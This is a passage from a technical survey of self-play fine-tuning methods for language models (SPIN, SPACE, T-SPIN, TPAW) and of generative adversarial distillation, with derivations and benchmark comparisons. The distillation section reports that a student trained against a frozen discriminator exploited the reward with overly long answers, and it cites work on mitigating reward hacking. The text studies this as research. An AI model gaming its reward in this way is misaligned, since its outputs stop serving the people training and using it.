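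The later rounds also differed from the published algorithm, which uses only answers from the latest model. From round 2 onward, the experiment added the preceding round's 50,000 synthetic answers to the 50,000 new ones. The negatives were then an equal mixture of answers from $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t-1}$, while the reference was $\pi_t$ alone. The theorem doesn't cover this mixture. If $\pi_t$ in the three-answer example has reached the expert's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but half the negatives still come from the SFT model, the next optimum at $\beta=1$ is about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The older negatives push the policy past the expert's distribution, further from the SFT model.

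The older answers may still have helped by keeping the policy from returning to earlier mistakes. Chen and colleagues didn't run SPIN without them, so their results don't show whether the older answers helped. Keeping them doubled the training time in each later round, from 4.3 to 8.6 hours on eight A100 chips, while generating the new answers took about an hour and a half.

### How maximum likelihood produces negatives

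A second paper from 2024 arrived at nearly the same loss without a game. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, kept the likelihood objective of SFT but adjusted a reward instead of adjusting the policy directly. A reward $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ determines a policy, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y^+\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi_\phi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}.$$

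A reward is good, on this definition, if the policy that is best for it would probably write what the expert wrote. Taking the logarithm gives three terms:

$$\log\pi_\phi(y^+\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)+\frac{r_\phi(x,y^+)}{\beta}-\log Z_\phi(x).$$

The first doesn't depend on $\phi$, and the second raises the reward of the demonstration. The third contains a sum over every possible answer, and its gradient is

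$$\nabla_\phi\log Z_\phi(x)=\sum_y\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}.$$

The fraction inside the sum is just $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$, so the sum is an average over answers from that policy. Putting the terms together,

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y^+\mid x)\big]=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y^+)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y^-\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y^-)\big]\Big).$$

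The negatives in this objective arise from $Z_\phi$, without being added separately, because an answer's probability depends on its reward relative to the rewards of all the other answers. The gradient requires these negatives to be sampled from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Each update changes the reward, and therefore that policy, so the next update needs new samples. Answers from a fixed SFT model would approximate the gradient only while that model was still close to the optimal policy.

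If the reward can take any value, $\pi_\phi$ can be any distribution the reference allows, and the best one is the distribution that SFT aims for. Any improvement over SFT must therefore come from limits on the reward. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that the reference finds equally likely, where the expert always gives the third. SFT pushes the third answer's probability to 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, the reward-based policy gives that answer a probability of at most $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 58% for $R=\beta=1$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ it is 99.99%, almost the same as SFT. A neural network's limits are harder to describe, but they could have a similar effect.

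### The explicit and implicit versions

Li and colleagues derive two algorithms from the gradient. The explicit one, reward-learning fine-tuning, alternates between training a separate reward model and training the policy. The reward model takes several steps on demonstrations and recent policy answers, and then the policy trains on the new reward.

Their experiment ran this cycle only once, so the policy still trained on a frozen reward. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred answers in Anthropic's HH dataset, then used the 10,000 answers that a public reward model scored highest as demonstrations. The method produced higher-scoring answers than further SFT on the same 10,000.

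This setup, which pairs demonstrations with an SFT model's answers and keeps the reward frozen, worked very badly for Sun and van der Schaar. The result here was better, likely because the labels were right more often. The model that selected the demonstrations also did the final scoring, so the comparison with SFT is less independent than it looks, although both methods used the same selected data.

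The implicit version replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and trains the policy directly. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y^-\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

However, the second term is always zero, because it is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is fixed at one. This leaves the ordinary SFT gradient. When a policy trains directly on its likelihood, negatives sampled from the current policy therefore add only noise.

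So the working algorithm must differ from SFT for two other reasons. First, Li and colleagues pass the score gap through the same log-sigmoid as SPIN, which gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Negatives that have become much more likely than they were under the reference then count for more than others, so the cancellation fails. Second, they reuse each batch of samples for many updates. Later updates therefore use samples from a slightly older model, and subtracting the gradient of those samples pushes the policy away from that model.

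The same reasoning applies to SPIN. At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so every score gap is zero and every pair has equal weight. The first update is therefore, on average, a scaled-down SFT update. The negatives affect the average update only once the policy has moved away from $\pi_t$. If a trainer refreshed both the negatives and the reference after every update, SPIN would become SFT.

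### Does refreshing more often help?

Li and colleagues present SPIN as a special case of their implicit algorithm. The two are the same for a single round of sampling. They also treat two rounds of their algorithm as two rounds of SPIN, but this is exact only if the reference model is updated along with the negatives, and their pseudocode keeps it fixed.

They varied how often the policy generated new negatives, again using 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The table sorts their leaderboard averages by total passes over the data, since some settings used twice as many as others. The models' averages started at 37.27 and 59.48.

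| Model and training | New negatives every 2 passes (SPIN) | Every 0.4 passes | Every 0.25 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 2 passes | 37.35 | 37.36 | 37.43 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 4 passes | 37.18 | 37.69 | 37.57 |
| Zephyr-7B-SFT, 2 passes | 60.32 | 60.71 | 59.85 |
| Zephyr-7B-SFT, 4 passes | 61.02 | 61.03 | 60.25 |

Li and colleagues recommend refreshing the negatives about five times in two passes, but the evidence for this is weak. The best result on the larger model, 61.03, is only 0.01 points above SPIN's second round. On the smaller model no result changed by more than half a point, and the table has no error ranges. Zephyr did worst with the most frequent refreshing, at both training lengths. This may be because very fresh negatives bring the method closer to SFT, which doesn't help that model, but it could also be noise.

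Zephyr's averages here aren't comparable with those in the SPIN paper, because the two groups scored some of the tests differently. On GSM8K, the same SFT model got 31.9% here and 26.8% in the SPIN paper. After two rounds of SPIN, the scores nearly agreed, at 35.6% and 35.8%. So much of the GSM8K gain in the SPIN paper may come from how the SFT model was tested.

The convergence theorem in the 2024 paper covers both algorithms. With $T$ rounds of sampling and $K$ updates in each, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most of order $1/\sqrt{TK}+1/T$. The proof assumes that probabilities stay above some minimum and that their gradients are bounded and change smoothly. The second term comes from stale samples, and more updates per round don't reduce it, so the bound can't approach zero with a single round. A small gradient shows only that training has settled, and Li and colleagues say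 it isn't clear what the policy converges to.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

The likelihood objective is equivalent to a game between reward and policy like the one in Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out this connection for SPIN and related methods in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. In their account, each method is a game with a particular penalty on the reward, and the penalty determines which distance between policy and expert the method reduces. SPIN's logistic loss corresponds to a KL divergence. Using the raw score gap instead would correspond to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

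Their main result bounds the duality gap, the total amount that the two players could still gain by switching strategies, each with the other's held fixed. After $K$ rounds the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed, $D$ bounds the KL divergence from the expert to any policy, and $B$ measures how far the reward may have to move. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds.

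The bound doesn't cover SPIN as people run it. It requires a limit on the reward, but SPIN's reward has none, since the log-likelihood ratio of a long answer can become very large. It also requires the raw score gap in place of the logistic loss, an extra penalty that keeps each reward close to the previous one, and models able to represent the expert and the true reward. Finally, it applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, while in practice people use the last one.

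A separate result does cover logistic SPIN. If $\beta\ge1$ and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the expert to the policy by at most $1-1/\beta$. At $\beta=5$, each round removes at least a fifth of the remaining divergence. The proof doesn't extend to $\beta=0.1$, the setting at which SPIN would diverge if every round reached its optimum.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then designed a variant with a limited reward, called SPIF. It trains the implicit reward toward +0.5 on demonstrations and −0.5 on negatives by least squares, plus a penalty for large changes. Without that penalty, the ideal reward for a policy $\pi$ is

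$$\frac12\cdot\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}=D-\frac12,$$

where $D$ is now the probability that an ideal classifier gives to the answer being a demonstration. This is the reward that Bou and colleagues chose for stability, shifted by a constant.

They compared the methods on 50,000 UltraChat examples, over five random seeds. The averages below are over four tests of knowledge and common sense.

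| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SPIN, 3 rounds | SPIF, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN's advantage over SFT has almost disappeared, though it still led on GSM8K by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B. SFT and SPIN seem to have started from the same models here, whereas in the original comparison Chen and colleagues started from a model that SFT could no longer improve. The four tests here also leave out TruthfulQA, one of the two tests where SPIN had gained most. UltraChat's answers are old enough that Qwen3 may often write better ones, in which case many of the labels are wrong.

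SPIF and SPIN both sampled from the latest policy and kept the preceding round's answers, so SPIF's lead suggests that the form of the reward can matter as much as the source of the negatives. SPIN's gradients on Qwen3-4B began near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, an instability that other fixes also target. SPIF's own gains levelled off after three of six rounds, as one would expect, since imitation trains a policy only to match the demonstrations.

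### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Limiting the size of an implicit reward doesn't change how it generalises. Razin and colleagues traced the reward's reliance on particular tokens to how a single update affects other answers.

Suppose training has just raised a demonstration above a negative. To keep the mathematics simple, Razin and colleagues hold the language model's internal representations fixed. The explicit reward of a new answer then changes in proportion to

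$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\;h_{+}-h_{-}\big\rangle,$$

where each $h$ is the representation of an answer together with its prompt. If the new answer means much the same as the demonstration, its representation is probably similar, and its reward rises too, even if the two have no words in common.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. When the two tokens are the same and their contexts are similar, the pair raises the new answer's reward. When the tokens differ but either would fit in the other's place, the pair often lowers it, because raising the probability of one word takes probability from its alternatives. In the bread example, making "freeze it" more likely can make "put it in the freezer" less likely.

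To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of reward to prefer four hand-written statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both ranked those statements perfectly. When the statements were reworded, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's fell to about 2%, meaning it ranked almost all the new wordings backwards. The researchers also proved that, with fixed representations and one-token answers, an implicit reward never does better than chance on tokens missing from its training data.

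The difference was smaller on ordinary chat preferences, where explicit rewards ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly and implicit rewards ranked 65% correctly. The token argument doesn't explain why the same implicit rewards did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, by 72% to 62%.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against a rival explanation, that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them because it is also a policy. They tested this on finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, a puzzle where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99% of the time, though the same model couldn't produce a single valid route.

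Poor ranking of reworded text can harm SPIN's policy even though SPIN never uses its implicit reward to score answers from other sources, because the reward and the policy are the same network. When the reward scores a good paraphrase of the demonstration too low, the policy becomes less likely to write it. Fresh negatives correct the opposite mistake, since a bad answer that has become too likely will appear in the next round's samples and training will make it less likely. They don't help when a good answer has become too rare, because it won't appear in those samples, and it won't be among the demonstrations unless an expert happened to use the same words.

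## When self-generated negatives come to resemble the demonstrations: SPACE and T-SPIN

As the policy improves, its answers become harder to distinguish from the demonstrations. This is SPIN's goal, but the policy may then have little to learn from in later rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute to this the instability they saw when they ran SPIN for five rounds on two models. Both models' average scores peaked in the third round and then fell. Their alternative, SPACE (self-play via noise-contrastive estimation), scores the demonstration and the negative separately.

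### When both answers are the same

SPIN's loss on a contrast pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where the gap $\Delta$ is the demonstration's implicit reward minus the negative's. If the negative is identical to the demonstration, the two rewards cancel, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the parameters, and its gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that once the policy matches the expert, every policy minimises the loss, so training can drift or even collapse.

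That conclusion requires the answers to match pair by pair, which is much stricter than matching distributions. Two samples from the same distribution are usually different texts. Suppose the policy $\pi_t$ already matches the demonstrations, and let $v$ be the variance of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ over its answers, where $\pi_\theta$ is the copy in training. This variance is zero until the copy changes. For small changes, the average SPIN loss is about

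$$\log 2+\frac{\beta^2 v}{4}.$$

The loss is lowest when the copy stays where it is, which agrees with the fixed-point theorem of Chen and colleagues. But the loss rises very slowly as the copy moves away. At $\beta=0.1$, which they used for most rounds, the curvature is a hundredth of what it would be at $\beta=1$.

The diagnosis seems most plausible if sampling noise does the damage, since a flat loss alone has zero gradient and would leave the policy unchanged. When the policy's answers nearly match the demonstrations, the useful part of the gradient shrinks, but the random differences between two answers don't. RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, also scales up small gradients, so the policy could take nearly full-sized steps in almost random directions.

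### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE uses the policy itself as a classifier. With $\mu$ negatives for every demonstration, it sets

$$D_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\mu\,\pi_t(y\mid x)},$$

which would be the probability that $y$ is a demonstration if $\pi_\theta$ were the expert's distribution. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_\theta(x,y^+)+\mu\log\big(1-D_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

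This is NCE with the policy as the model and the previous round's policy as the noise.

When $\mu=1$ and the negative is identical to the demonstration, the loss on the pair is $\log 4$, about 1.39, if training leaves the answer's probability unchanged. The loss rises to about 2.21 if the answer becomes seven times as likely, or a seventh as likely. So the loss does depend on the parameters, but it is lowest when the probability stays the same, which means the pair holds the policy in place without giving it anything new to learn.

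SPACE is also more like SPIN than this case suggests. If $\mu=1$, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction at the start of a round, when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$. When the policy matches the demonstrations, the average SPACE loss is about $\log 4+v/4$, so it has the same curvature as SPIN's at $\beta=1$. Some of SPACE's stability could therefore come from having no small $\beta$ in its reward, rather than from scoring the answers separately.

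Wang and colleagues prove that the SPACE loss is lowest when the policy equals the demonstration distribution, and that a policy that has reached this distribution stays there in the next round. Like the NCE theorems, the proofs assume unlimited data, a flexible enough model and noise that covers every answer the expert might write. They also assume that training finds the global minimum. Under these assumptions a single round would be enough, so the theorems can't explain why five rounds of real training should go smoothly. SPIN has the same two properties at $\beta=1$.

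### Five rounds on Mistral and Zephyr

The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and started from either the pretrained Mistral-7B or the fine-tuned Zephyr model from the original SPIN work. The table gives the average over ten tests.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
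| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round on both models. On Mistral, its GSM8K score rose from 37.68% to 46.02%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 23.63% to 35.90%. GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA account for about three quarters of the total gain. On Zephyr, SPACE and SPIN were only 0.21 points apart after three rounds, and most of SPACE's final lead came from SPIN's decline.

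Wang and colleagues also built self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, two preference-training losses that depend on score differences, and both versions also had trouble. With the IPO version, Zephyr's GSM8K score fell from 32.3% to 16.7% in a single round. This supports the view that losses based on score differences are fragile, but such a sudden drop looks more like a failed training run than a gradual loss of information.

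In one example from the SPACE paper, the prompt includes a news story and asks which song a singer dedicated to his grandfather. Mistral replied with a numbered list of four songs, but by the third round the trained model's answer matched the demonstration word for word. SPIN would learn nothing from this identical pair, but that is not a loss because the model already gives the demonstrated answer.

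Raising the number of negatives per demonstration helped early and then stopped helping:

| Negatives per demonstration ($\mu$) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 18.4 |

NCE theory predicts these diminishing returns, but the averages don't show that extra negatives helped one skill and hurt another. After two rounds, using seven negatives instead of one raised the IFEval score from 31.5% to 40.6% but lowered GSM8K from 45.4% to 41.3%. Wang and colleagues chose $\mu=1$ to limit computation.

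Two rounds of SPACE on 50,000 demonstrations gave Mistral a higher average score than SFT on 200,000, even when SFT's data included each demonstration twice. More passes over the first round's negatives didn't match a second round with new ones. Chen and colleagues had found the same for SPIN. Negatives growing too similar to the demonstrations can't explain why the extra passes plateaued, because those passes all used the same negatives.

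### An anchor from the initial model

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, kept a gap-based loss but added a second gap that should stay open. Their method, triplet-based self-play fine-tuning (T-SPIN), uses three answers to each prompt: the demonstration $y^+$, the latest policy's answer $y^-$, and an answer $y_0$ from the model as it was before the first round. The loss is

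$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\Big)+w\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\Big)\Big],$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $w=0.1$ by default. The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest answer, and the second ranks the latest answer above the initial one. In the first round $y^-$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, so $w$ is zero.

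The initial answers never change, so they serve as an anchor. If $y^-$ becomes identical to $y^+$, the first term is constant, but the second compares the demonstration with the initial model's answer, as in the first round, with a tenth of the weight. The anchor therefore still provides a training signal, but about differences that the policy has probably mostly learned by then. It also relies on the unchecked assumption that each later answer is better than the initial one.

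T-SPIN also drops the reference policy. SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under $\pi_t$, so an answer can earn a high reward and still be improbable. In SPIN's second round, nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower log-likelihood. Wang, Sun and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between training and generation, and remove it by replacing the KL penalty in SPIN's game with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. The derivation otherwise follows SPIN's and gives the score $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$, which doesn't depend on a reference policy.

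The mismatch is less alarming than it sounds. If a policy matched the demonstrations perfectly, its own answer would still be the likelier of the two about half the time. Dropping the reference also moves the point where training would settle. With the first term alone, the best policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If $\pi_t$ already matches the demonstrations, the ratio is 1 for every answer, so the best next policy gives all answers the same probability. In the invented example with expert probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a policy that matched the expert exactly would move to one third for each answer. Adding the anchor, with the SFT model as the initial model, only changes these probabilities to about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. Real training stops long before that point, but T-SPIN depends on stopping early, which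 SPACE in theory doesn't need to do.

The results were good all the same. The table gives averages on Zephyr over ten tests, eight of which the SPACE paper also used.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without the anchor | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

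Another version kept the anchor but restored the reference policy, and it scored below T-SPIN in every round.

On Zephyr, T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations passed SFT on all 200,000 by its second round, scoring 42.56 to SFT's 42.01. The claim that T-SPIN needs only 25% of the samples is weaker than this result suggests, because Zephyr had already been trained on the full 200,000 before the experiment began. In the fairer comparison, on Mistral, SFT on the full set scored 44.17, and T-SPIN didn't pass it until the fourth round, when it scored 44.90.

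An example from the paper suggests that much of the early progress was in form. When asked to write a thank-you card to an organisation that had helped in a crisis, the initial model listed ten questions about the organisation. After two rounds, the model still listed five questions before writing the letter. From the third round on, it wrote only the letter, laid out like the demonstration. The anchor is well suited to removing a habit like this because the initial answers show it clearly.

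### A team of checkpoints

*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes negatives from the three latest checkpoints instead of one. Its method, TPAW, also computes three implicit rewards, using each of those checkpoints in turn as the reference. For each pair of answers, it gives more weight to the rewards that separate the pair poorly. If a demonstration has become less likely than it was under a given checkpoint, the corresponding reward is negative, and TPAW multiplies it by six to penalize the drop more heavily.

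After four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, TPAW averaged 65.77 on six older tests and 20.84 on six harder ones, compared with 64.88 and 19.60 for SPIN. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it led by 0.15 and 0.50 points. Trained on GSM8K's own problems, the Qwen model scored 56.9% with TPAW, 54.6% with SPIN, and 55.7% with TPAW without the extra checkpoints. The standard error for a GSM8K score of this size is about 1.4 points, and the researchers chose the weights that scored best on GSM8K. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for using several checkpoints instead of one.

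### Is a vanishing gap the cause?

If training succeeds, the gap between the policy's outputs and the demonstrations should shrink, and the policy's scores should level off once it catches up. A decline in scores would need another explanation, but the evidence for a decline is mixed.

In the TPAW experiments, which followed the original SPIN implementation, SPIN mostly levelled off. Its average on the older tests rose in all four rounds on Qwen and stayed between 64.7 and 64.9 on Llama. Scores in Chen and colleagues' own experiments also kept rising, though the more cautious settings they used in later rounds may have limited any damage.

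SPIN's results also vary a lot between runs. The SPACE and T-SPIN papers, which share a lead author, both ran it on Mistral with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. After two rounds, one run scored 32.9% on GSM8K and the other 39.7%. On Zephyr, both papers report an IFEval score of 14.5% after three rounds, but by the fifth round it had fallen to 11.8% in one and risen to 22.9% in the other. These differences are much larger than the declines in average score after the third round, which are one point or less.

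The T-SPIN ablation is the best available test of the diagnosis, and its results count against the diagnosis. Without the anchor, T-SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the demonstration and the latest answer, so it is constant for identical pairs, like SPIN's. Yet the average score of this version didn't fall in the last three rounds. The anchor's benefit was also largest in the second round, at 3.1 points, and between 1.2 and 1.7 points afterwards. If the anchor worked by making up for a closing gap, its benefit should have grown as the policy improved.

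Direct measurements of the gap don't show it closing either. Every round of SPIN starts with a gap of zero, so the relevant measure is how far the gap opens during training. In the second round on Zephyr, the reward still separated demonstrations from negatives, although the average score fell slightly. The papers don't report SPIN's gap for the fourth and fifth rounds, when the declines were clearer.

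Overfitting from repeated demonstrations can't alone explain SPIN's decline. Five rounds with two passes each expose the policy to every demonstration ten times, but SPACE and T-SPIN reused their demonstrations just as often and kept improving. Repeated imitation can still hurt. In the TPAW paper, a second pass of SFT lowered Qwen's average on the older tests from 56.28 to 55.37, and a third left it at 55.48.

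SPIN's decline doesn't look like memorisation either. A model that memorised its demonstrations would give them higher probabilities, but under SPIN their implicit reward fell during training, meaning they became less likely than at the start of the round. The gap between the demonstrations' reward and the negatives' reward widened only because the negatives' reward fell faster. Wang and colleagues observed this in the first round, before the negatives could have come to resemble the demonstrations. Under SPACE, the demonstrations' reward rose in the first round and then stayed near zero.

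These observations fit a policy that drifts away from the demonstrations better than they fit an empty loss or memorisation. SPIN's small $\beta$ could cause this drift, since SPIN's loss keeps rewarding a wider gap long after a loss with $\beta=1$ would have levelled off. Li, Zhang and colleagues point instead to SPIN's unbounded reward, but SPACE uses the same unbounded log ratio without declining, so that can't be the whole explanation.

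Two measurements that none of the three papers reports would help settle the question. Comparing SPIN at $\beta=1$ with SPACE would show whether separate scoring matters when the coefficient is the same. Tracking the likelihood of held-out demonstrations would distinguish overfitting from drift. Overfitting would make the training demonstrations more likely and the held-out ones less likely, while drift would make both less likely.

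## A frozen reward against one updated with the student: generative adversarial distillation

In self-play fine-tuning, the reward and the policy are the same network, so updating one updates the other. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in November 2025, uses a separate discriminator as the reward. They trained one student against a frozen discriminator and another against one that kept learning. The frozen discriminator failed within a few hundred steps.

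Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. Here the teacher is GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but no probabilities. The teacher's answers are the demonstrations, the student is the policy, and the student's current answers are the negative samples.

### The training loop

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer. Training makes three passes over 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the first pass, a warm-up, the student learns from GPT-5-Chat's answers by supervised fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

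In the other two passes, training alternates between the student and the discriminator. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the above-average ones more likely. The discriminator then trains on eight contrast pairs, each pairing one of those answers with GPT-5-Chat's, and the updated discriminator scores the next batch of answers.

GPT-4o judged the results by writing its own reference answer to each test prompt and rating both that answer and the student's out of ten. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' total, so 50 means parity. If the reference answer is rated 8, a rise from 50 to 51.5 means the student's rating increased by about half a point. The main test used held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, and the last three columns average results on three other sets of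 instructions.

| Student | Main: before | Main: fine-tuning | Main: GAD | Others: before | Others: fine-tuning | Others: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

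On the main test, GAD beat fine-tuning by about 1.5 points on the Qwen models and 0.5 on the Llama models. The Qwen gain is roughly what a student gets from moving up one size, since the 7B model with GAD scored about the same as the 14B model with fine-tuning. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, slightly below the 14B student. Human annotators compared three of the GAD students with their fine-tuned and untrained versions. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

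### Freezing the discriminator

For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass, held it fixed, and trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it with the same reinforcement learning objective as in GAD. Lack of training therefore probably doesn't explain the results.

The student trained with the frozen discriminator was exploiting the reward after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average, and no longer resembled the teacher's. Ye and colleagues report that the student trained with the updated discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps. A standard run has about 2,400 steps, and a third of them are warm-up.

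Sun and van der Schaar's frozen reward, trained on the same kind of pairs, also went wrong, picking worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Li, Li and colleagues got a useful result from one cycle with a frozen reward, so freezing doesn't always fail, but it becomes riskier as the policy moves further from the answers the classifier was trained on.

Neither the teacher nor the fixed student wrote many 1,300-token answers, so the discriminator could give such answers almost any score without increasing its training loss. Their scores depend on whatever trend it learned from ordinary answers. The fine-tuned 7B Qwen model averaged 320 tokens on the main test, and GPT-5-Chat averaged 329. A discriminator could learn from such a gap to score longer answers slightly higher, which would do no harm around 320 tokens but could make the scores of 1,300-token answers far too high. It isn't known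 whether this happened in the experiment, but the problem is general. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward that is accurate on its training answers isn't guaranteed to be accurate on the answers that optimisation finds.

Even a perfect classifier would fail if frozen. Suppose the teacher rambles once in 10,000 answers, and the fixed student that the classifier is trained against rambles once in 100,000. The correct log ratio for a rambling answer is log 10, or 2.3, so the reward encourages rambling. If the student later rambles in 10% of its answers, the log ratio against its current outputs is log 0.001, or −6.9. A discriminator updated with the student can learn this new value, but a frozen one still gives rambling answers a reward of 2.3.

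GAD's KL penalty does little to prevent this because its coefficient is only 0.001. The earlier calculations showed that such a small coefficient suits fresh negatives, but it magnifies the errors of a frozen reward.

The two runs differ in little except whether the discriminator is updated, so they are strong evidence that a frozen discriminator fails under GAD's settings. They are weaker evidence that it must be updated at every step, since updating it every few hundred steps might have been enough. A larger KL penalty or earlier stopping might also have kept the frozen version from failing. Wiliński and colleagues later compared frozen and refitted rewards on named features, which make it easier to see what the policy exploits.

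There are also ways to restrain a reward without constantly retraining it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* recommends estimating the reward's uncertainty, often with several reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the policy's answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits already found, which suggests that retraining once doesn't remove every weakness.

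Continually updating the reward can make training unstable. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines a discriminator with an automatic checker, reports that engineering work reduced this instability but didn't eliminate it. When Ma and colleagues reran GAD, they tested the discriminator on fresh pairs before each of 748 updates. It picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average, but its accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. Mixing in old negatives reduced this problem.

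### What the warm-up does

Ye and colleagues removed each half of the warm-up in turn, using the 7B Qwen student:

| Training | Main test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| GAD with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |

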